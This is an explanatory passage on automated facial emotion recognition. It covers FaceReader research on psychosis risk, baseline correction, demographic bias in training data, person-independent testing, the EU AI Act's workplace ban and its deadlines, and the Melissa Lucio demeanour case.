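About 30% of people with schizophrenia have blunted affect, a marked reduction in visible expression, but earlier studies suggest that they may feel as much as other people do. *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms* (Bertrand, Pokorny and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap between expression and feeling in people at high risk of psychosis. The researchers applied FaceReader to the first ten minutes of video interviews with 101 people at high risk and 41 others. The two groups did not differ significantly in valence or arousal. Of nine outputs, only disgust was higher in the high-risk group, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and medication and corrected for multiple tests.

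The high-risk participants also rated their reactions to 90 pictures, and these ratings had almost no relation to their facial scores. This is a loose test, because the facial scores came from the interview and the ratings from the pictures. People with happier faces also tended to have *more* trouble with motivation and pleasure (*r* = .21), which complicates screening patients by camera. That correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but happy expressions improved the prediction of these symptoms in a further analysis controlling for age, sex and reactions to the pictures. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the smiles may have been a learned social habit.

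Parkinson's disease often reduces spontaneous facial movement, including blinking, a symptom called hypomimia or masked face. A patient may enjoy a conversation and barely smile. FaceReader's rules would give that patient a valence near zero and a low arousal, and an observer without medical training might also take the patient for bored or sad, so the software and the observer could agree and both be wrong.

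**Age.** In older faces, folds between the brows can look like action unit 4, and drooping corners of the mouth like action unit 15, even when the muscles are relaxed.

### The resting face and baseline correction

Some people's faces look cross or sad at rest at any age, and software that interprets this appearance as a mood makes the same error all day. In Bertrand and colleagues' ten-minute interviews, a person's average scores in one part predicted those in another with a reliability of .97 to .99. Software that responds partly to the shape of the face, the lighting or a habitual expression would produce such steady scores, but so would a steady mood.

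Baseline correction, the subtraction of a person's resting score, deals with only part of the problem. Suppose Mara and Tom hear the same joke and enjoy it equally. Mara's resting face looks stern but is very mobile. Tom's looks mildly pleasant and moves little. The figures are imaginary:

| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Valence output at rest | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Valence output after the joke | +0.10 | +0.15 |
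| Change from rest | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Output for the broadest smile they can make | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Change as a share of the largest possible change | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 |

The raw outputs suggest that Tom enjoyed the joke slightly more. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of Mara's stern face, but then she seems to have enjoyed it three times as much as Tom, because her face moves more. Their scores become equal only after dividing by each person's range.

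A person's range of expression is harder to obtain than their baseline. A posed smile depends on voluntary control of the face, so it may be a poor guide to how broadly someone smiles spontaneously, particularly in a patient with a neurological condition.

Subtracting a person's baseline also discards information about their mood when the baseline was taken. If a driver is already miserable when he starts the car, and the software takes its baseline then, it will record his misery as neutral. The corrected score measures only change since the baseline, which suits an advertiser showing a series of clips but not a clinician who wants to know whether a patient has been low for weeks.

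### Errors by skin colour, sex and age

In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when both groups smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap closed as the smiles widened. The software is long out of date. The study also had no reports of what the players felt, so it measured the difference between the groups, not the error for either.

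Differences of this kind can come from biased sampling or from biased labels, which need different remedies.

**Biased sampling.** When a group is rare in the training data, a system has fewer examples to learn from and its developers have fewer chances to notice its mistakes. Hu, Kollias and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Affect Analysis*, labelled the faces in AffectNet and five other collections by apparent race, gender and age. Two annotators labelled about 20,000 images from each collection, and a model trained on their labels labelled the rest. About 77% of AffectNet's 287,651 training images show white people, 8% show Black people and 1% show people aged 70 or over.

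The usual test set contains just 27 images of people aged 70 or over. If a system classified 60% of such faces correctly in the long run, its measured accuracy on these 27 could easily be as low as 42% or as high as 78%. Hu and colleagues re-divided the collection to put 1,061 such images in the test set, which narrows the range to 57–63%.

They then trained dozens of systems to name expressions and scored them with F1, which combines how many faces of each kind a system finds with how often its labels are right. The table compares the score for all faces with the average of the scores for each group, which counts small groups as heavily as large ones:

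| System and test images | All faces | Average over race groups | Average over genders | Average over age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ on RAF-DB | 78.9 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| ResNet50 on AffectNet (seven expressions) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 56.4 |

Age makes the most difference in both rows and gender the least. For valence and arousal, Hu and colleagues similarly define a "local CCC" as the average of each group's concordance correlation coefficient. A buyer should ask for this figure as well as the overall score.

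Skin colour is harder to audit. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) sorted AffectNet's faces into light, medium and dark groups by measuring the colour of the skin in each image. Only 52 of the 2,864 test images fell into the dark group. The share of expressions that a small network recognised differed by up to .11 between groups. This gap does not show that the network did worse on dark faces, because the paper's figures for the eight expressions average highest for dark skin (.50, against .41 for light and .39 for medium). With only about six dark-skinned faces per expression, the gap may be due to chance. Measuring skin colour in a different way changed both the groups and the size of the gap.

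Unequal sampling does not always do much harm. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) found that AffectNet generalises well despite its imbalances. But *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025) cites evidence that networks can amplify an imbalance as well as inherit it. Errors can also begin before software judges expression, when it locates the eyes, nose and mouth. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction*, Parte, Valle and colleagues (2026) note that researchers had studied demographic bias widely in later steps but not in this one.

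More training pictures do not help if raters consistently misjudge a group. Suppose raters score the resting faces of older people 0.2 too low for valence. A system trained on a balanced collection with a million older faces would learn to reproduce that error precisely. Testing it against labels from similar raters would not reveal the error.

Emotion labels depend on who supplies them. *ARBEE* (2018), a project on recognising emotion from body movement, compared the ratings that different people gave the same videos. The raters' ethnicity made a significant difference to valence, arousal or dominance in 13 of 27 comparisons, while their age and gender rarely mattered. In one comparison, the average arousal rating was 7.20 among Asian raters, 8.27 among African American raters and 8.21 among white raters. These figures don't show which raters were closest to the truth.

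One way to detect biased labels is to compare the labels given to different people making the same expression. The six-country study by Brooks and colleagues came close to this: randomly assigned people imitated the same photographs. Another way is to compare the labels with people's own reports, separately for each group.

General-purpose models are also at risk of bias. Tsangko and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's reliance on a few cues, such as eyebrow position, makes biased output more likely. For example, the model might always rate someone with naturally high eyebrows as pleased.

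### Why the test needs new people

A system can score well by recognising people instead of reading their expressions. Imagine a collection of videos in which people's average valence differs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each person's valence varies around their own average by 0.2. A developer shuffles all the frames and puts some from every video into both the training set and the test set. A network that has merely learned each person's face and average label then outputs that average for every test frame. The variance of its outputs is 0.09, the variance of the labels is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the covariance is 0.09, so:

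CCC = 2 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.13) = .82

This score would be far above the winning score in the 2026 contest, even though the network ignores expression. On the face of someone not in its training data, the network would have no average to use, and its score would fall to about 0. Neighbouring frames add to the problem. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if the frames are shuffled before they are divided into training and test sets, the test set contains near copies of the training images.

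The remedy is a person-independent test, which keeps each person in only one set, as the 2026 contest did. *AVEC 2016* (2016), an earlier contest in estimating valence and arousal, also did this and balanced the sets by gender and mother tongue. But Hu and colleagues found that some studies of the same collection separated people and others did not, so their scores cannot be compared.

### Fitting a system to one person

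A carmaker may reasonably want a system that will monitor the same driver for years to learn that driver's face. The test should then use recordings made after the training recordings, because randomly splitting frames from a single journey would put near copies in both the training and test sets.

Developers can adapt different parts of a system to an individual. Most simply, they can add a constant to the output for each person, as baseline correction does. They can also multiply the output by a second number to adjust for a face that moves a lot or very little. For a larger change, they can retrain the last layers of the network on one person's data, or give the network facts about the person, such as age or a clinical score, along with the picture.

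The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of things to adapt. Suppose a driver's reports of valence scatter around the system's estimates with a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical error in her constant is 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of reports, so 36 reports reduce it to 0.05. If her felt valence also has a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical error in the stretching factor is 0.17 after 36 reports and 0.07 after about 200. The Americans in Kuppens and colleagues' data took about a month to provide 200 reports. Thousands of video frames that share a single rating count as roughly one report.

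Ognjen Rudovic and colleagues tested a more elaborate system in 2018 on 35 children with autism, aged 3 to 13, during therapy sessions with a robot. They adapted a network to each child using the child's culture, gender, clinical scores and recordings of face, voice and body. Its estimates of valence, arousal and engagement agreed with experts' ratings at about .60, better than those of networks without the adaptation. Because the experts' ratings were the target, the study does not show whether the adaptation brought the estimates closer to what the children felt.

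There is some evidence that adapting automated readings to the individual improves their agreement with self-report, but only for the simplest adaptation, baseline correction. In Shepelenko and colleagues' experiment with photographs of dogs, it brought FaceReader's valence closer to viewers' own ratings, but only in averages over many viewers.

A system trained on a person's own reports also learns that person's reporting habits. A driver with a high valence focus may give almost the same arousal rating whether she is drowsy or alarmed, and a system fitted to her ratings would learn to do the same.

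## What counts as inferring an emotion, in use and in law

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has generally prohibited employers from using software to infer employees' emotions from their faces. Companies and regulators therefore have to decide which systems infer emotions and which only measure something related.

### The definition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* sets out. Biometric data come from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and include images of faces.

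The Act's recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain its articles. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives eleven examples of emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. Fear is missing, but the list is not exhaustive, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements, unless someone uses them to infer an emotion.

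Valence and arousal do not appear in the definition or among the examples. Even so, a developer is unlikely to succeed in arguing from Russell's work that a valence-arousal system reports core affect and not an emotion, because some of the examples are little more than positions on Russell's circle. "Excitement" is one of his eight original words, at 45°, so a system that outputs +0.7 for both valence and arousal has in effect output "excited".

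### The ban at work and in schools

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 attributes the ban partly to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. It lists shortcomings in reliability, specificity and generalisability, three of the criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their 2019 review.

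Those shortcomings would apply equally to software that watches shoppers or cinema audiences, which the ban does not cover. Unlike them, employees and pupils can hardly refuse, and the recital also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education. The exception is harder to reconcile with the scientific doubts, since a misreading can do more damage in a hospital or a cockpit than in a staff appraisal. The best argument for it is probably that medical devices have to pass other checks.

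The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that they do not bind the courts. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines apply the ban to recruitment and probation as well as to existing staff, and to inferences from voices, typing patterns and faces. Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow, and an employer cannot, for example, use it to monitor staff for stress or burnout in general.

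The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) stresses that the ban covers only systems that use biometric data. An employer who analyses the words of an employee's emails, and not how the employee types them, is therefore outside it. The ban applies to voice analysis but not to the analysis of transcripts, although in El-Tawil and colleagues' tests a language model that read transcripts sometimes matched speakers' own valence ratings much better than a system that analysed their voices.

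### Which duties apply in December 2026

Legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed several of its deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates. These are the ones that matter for emotion recognition:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban in workplaces and education |
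| 2 August 2025 | Penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for listed high-risk uses, which include emotion recognition outside the ban |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment did not postpone the duty to inform people. But it postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months. Those duties cover risk management, human oversight and the quality of training data, including how annotators labelled it. A company can therefore sell software that estimates shoppers' moods without yet having to meet the Act's standards for labelling training data.

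The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendment mainly bought time. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and would have preferred legislators to change them.

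### Four hard cases

The table gives the most likely classification of four systems under the Act. Other laws, such as data protection law, may restrict them too.

| System | Is it emotion recognition? | Does the workplace ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that warns drowsy drivers | No, because fatigue counts as a physical state | No |
| A tool that reads pain in patients who cannot speak | No, because pain counts as a physical state | No |
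| A call-centre score for arousal in the voice | Probably | To staff, but not to customers |
| A detector that reports only "smiling" | Not unless someone uses it to infer a feeling | Not until then |

Under Recital 18 of the EU AI Act, the definition of an emotion recognition system does not cover, for example, systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. On Russell's circle, however, sleepiness is the opposite of arousal, so a single arousal output can fall inside or outside the definition. A haulage company's software is detecting fatigue if it sounds an alarm when a driver's arousal falls to −0.8, but it is probably inferring agitation, which is an emotion, if it alerts a manager when arousal rises to +0.8.

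The company could then claim the safety exception, since an agitated driver may be dangerous. Drooping eyelids make the sleepy end of the arousal scale fairly easy to read, but arousal is hard to judge from the face of someone who is wide awake, so the exception would protect the use with the weakest evidence.

The exclusion of fatigue also seems broader than its purpose requires. The recital gives accident prevention only as an example, so the ban does not appear to stop an employer from scoring how tired office workers look.

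**Pain.** Cori Espelien at the University of Virginia is developing software that detects pain from small facial movements. The intended patients include infants, people with dementia and people with a breathing tube (Cole 2026, *Beyond the Pain Scale*). Espelien describes the research as using expressions to learn about people's "emotional state, and that includes pain". The International Association for the Study of Pain likewise defines pain as a sensory and emotional experience, and Georgiou and colleagues group it with felt emotion as a state that nobody can observe directly. The Act, however, does not count pain as an emotion.

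Inferring pain from a face involves the same step as inferring sadness and raises the same questions. Patients in pain may not grimace, and patients who grimace may be frightened or may just dislike a tube. Tools that read pain from faces are also harder to test, because the patients who most need them cannot report what they feel. A developer can test a tool on volunteers who put a hand in ice water and say how much it hurts, but then has to assume that a person with advanced dementia moves their face in the same way.

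There are good reasons to treat pain differently from emotions, but they concern the tool's benefits and would apply equally to software that detected fear in the same patients. Without a report from the patient, a nurse already relies on the face, so the software is an alternative to an observer's guess, not to the patient's own account. An alarm can also prompt the nurse to check for a cause.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban clearly covers a call centre that tracks its employees' anger, but it does not cover one that tracks its customers' anger. Customers have had a right to know about the analysis since August 2026. A call contains both voices, so unless the software separates them reliably, the company will also be scoring its staff.

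A supplier might say that its score measures only how loudly and quickly someone speaks. Recital 18 treats a raised voice as an obvious expression, like a frown, so a plain measurement of loudness falls outside the definition, but it would meet the definition if the supplier named the result "agitation".

The definition is less clear about a supplier who describes the score as a prediction of how agitated the voice would sound to listeners. That description would be accurate, since El-Tawil and colleagues' system could predict how aroused speakers sounded but not how aroused they said they felt. The definition refers to people's emotions without separating what they feel from what others perceive. Read literally, it would let such a supplier claim that it infers nobody's emotions, and the ban would apply only to companies that exaggerated what their product could do.

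A regulator would probably look at how the employer uses the score. A supervisor who sends an employee on a break because of a high score has treated it as a sign of what the employee feels, even if the manual describes the score differently.

In 2020 a Canon subsidiary installed doors at its Beijing office that opened when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News. Similar doors in Paris would probably not count as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act, because they respond to the movement of a mouth without inferring an emotion from it. The Act's definition does not depend on how much pressure a system puts on employees, though these doors apply more than many systems that do infer emotions, since anyone in a bad mood has to fake a smile to get to their desk.

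For the same reason, an employer could apparently count how often shop assistants smile and mention the total in their appraisals, but concluding from that total that an assistant was unhappy would break the ban. Software makes it easy to do this without noticing. "Lip corners raised, 0.7" describes a movement, while "Happy, 0.6" names an emotion, though the score is based on much the same movement. FaceReader then calculates a valence score from the happiness score by subtraction. To be safe, a company would have to store the first number and never show anyone the other two.

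### What suppliers say their scores mean

Microsoft had promised developers that its software would detect what a person is feeling. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the features of its Face service that inferred emotional states, estimated age and gender, or detected smiles. The company cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups of people.

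Microsoft made an exception for controlled uses that help people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind users. The exception makes sense because a blind user who asks about a friend's face mostly wants to know what a sighted person would see, and these systems learn to predict perceived affect.

Amazon kept its emotion labels and tells developers not to treat them as a determination of what a person feels inside. The disclaimer describes the product accurately, but it works only if customers follow it, because under Recital 18 detecting an expression stops being exempt once somebody uses it to infer an emotion. The disclaimer is harder to follow when an output is labelled "sad" than when it is labelled "lip corners lowered".

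Crime Story's *Emotion Recognition in the Criminal Justice System* quotes the same wording about internal emotional states and calls it "a much-needed caveat". Strangers have searched its author's gestures and expressions for signs of guilt ever since the author's arrest.

### Melissa Lucio

Melissa Lucio is on death row in Texas, in a case where a Texas Ranger took her lowered head and averted gaze as signs of guilt. No machine was involved. Her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, died of a head injury in February 2007, and Lucio said that the child had fallen down a flight of stairs. According to the Texas Observer, suspicion began that evening. An emergency worker found Lucio "extremely calm for the situation", and a detective noticed that she slouched and avoided eye contact, and concluded that she was ashamed of something she had done.

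The detective made two inferences, from posture to shame and from shame to guilt. Recital 18 lists shame, so software that made the first inference from a video would be an emotion recognition system. But the EU's ban would not stop the police from using it on a suspect, because an interview room is not the suspect's workplace or school. The second inference would be unsafe even if the first were right, because a mother might be ashamed of not having called a doctor sooner.

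Officers questioned Lucio for more than five hours. She denied aloud 86 times that she had harmed Mariah, and shook her head in denial another 35 times, according to the Innocence Project, which represents her (*Trial Judge Recognizes Melissa Lucio's Innocence*, 2025). She finally said, "I guess I did it." At her trial in 2008, the Ranger told the jury that he could recognise guilt from her demeanour.

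Bethany Brand, a trauma expert who later evaluated Lucio, offered another explanation for her calm. She concluded that Lucio had survived years of abuse by suppressing strong emotion. The jury heard no expert evidence of this kind. In *False Confessions*, the psychologist Saul Kassin writes, citing two reviews, that demeanour does not help at all to distinguish truth from deception. In *Judging Demeanor* (2025), the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr extend the objection to juries, which may convict defendants because they "look like criminals".

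Demeanour was only part of the case against Lucio. A medical examiner testified that only abuse could explain Mariah's injuries, and the child's body was covered in bruises. In 2024 the trial judge, Arturo Nelson, reviewed new medical evidence and found that the injuries came from an accidental fall. He also heard evidence from Barrett that no facial or bodily signal marks guilt in everyone, found the Ranger's testimony false, and recommended that the appeals court declare Lucio "actually innocent".

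The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused on 24 September 2026, by five votes to four. The majority declined to adopt any of Nelson's findings, which must include the one about the Ranger, saying that they reflected only Lucio's interpretation of the evidence (Runnels (2026), in *Lower court’s findings on Melissa Lucio’s innocence struck down*, quotes the opinion). Judge David Newell, dissenting, criticised the majority for ignoring the prosecutors' admission that they had withheld important evidence at the trial.

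Luis Saenz, the district attorney, agreed in 2024 that the conviction should not stand, but he has now asked for Lucio to be executed on 8 April 2027, as Runnels (2026) reported on 7 December 2026 in *Melissa Lucio's execution requested for April 8*. Her lawyers are opposing the date and preparing an appeal to the US Supreme Court, according to Davies (2026) in *New execution date sought for Melissa Lucio*.
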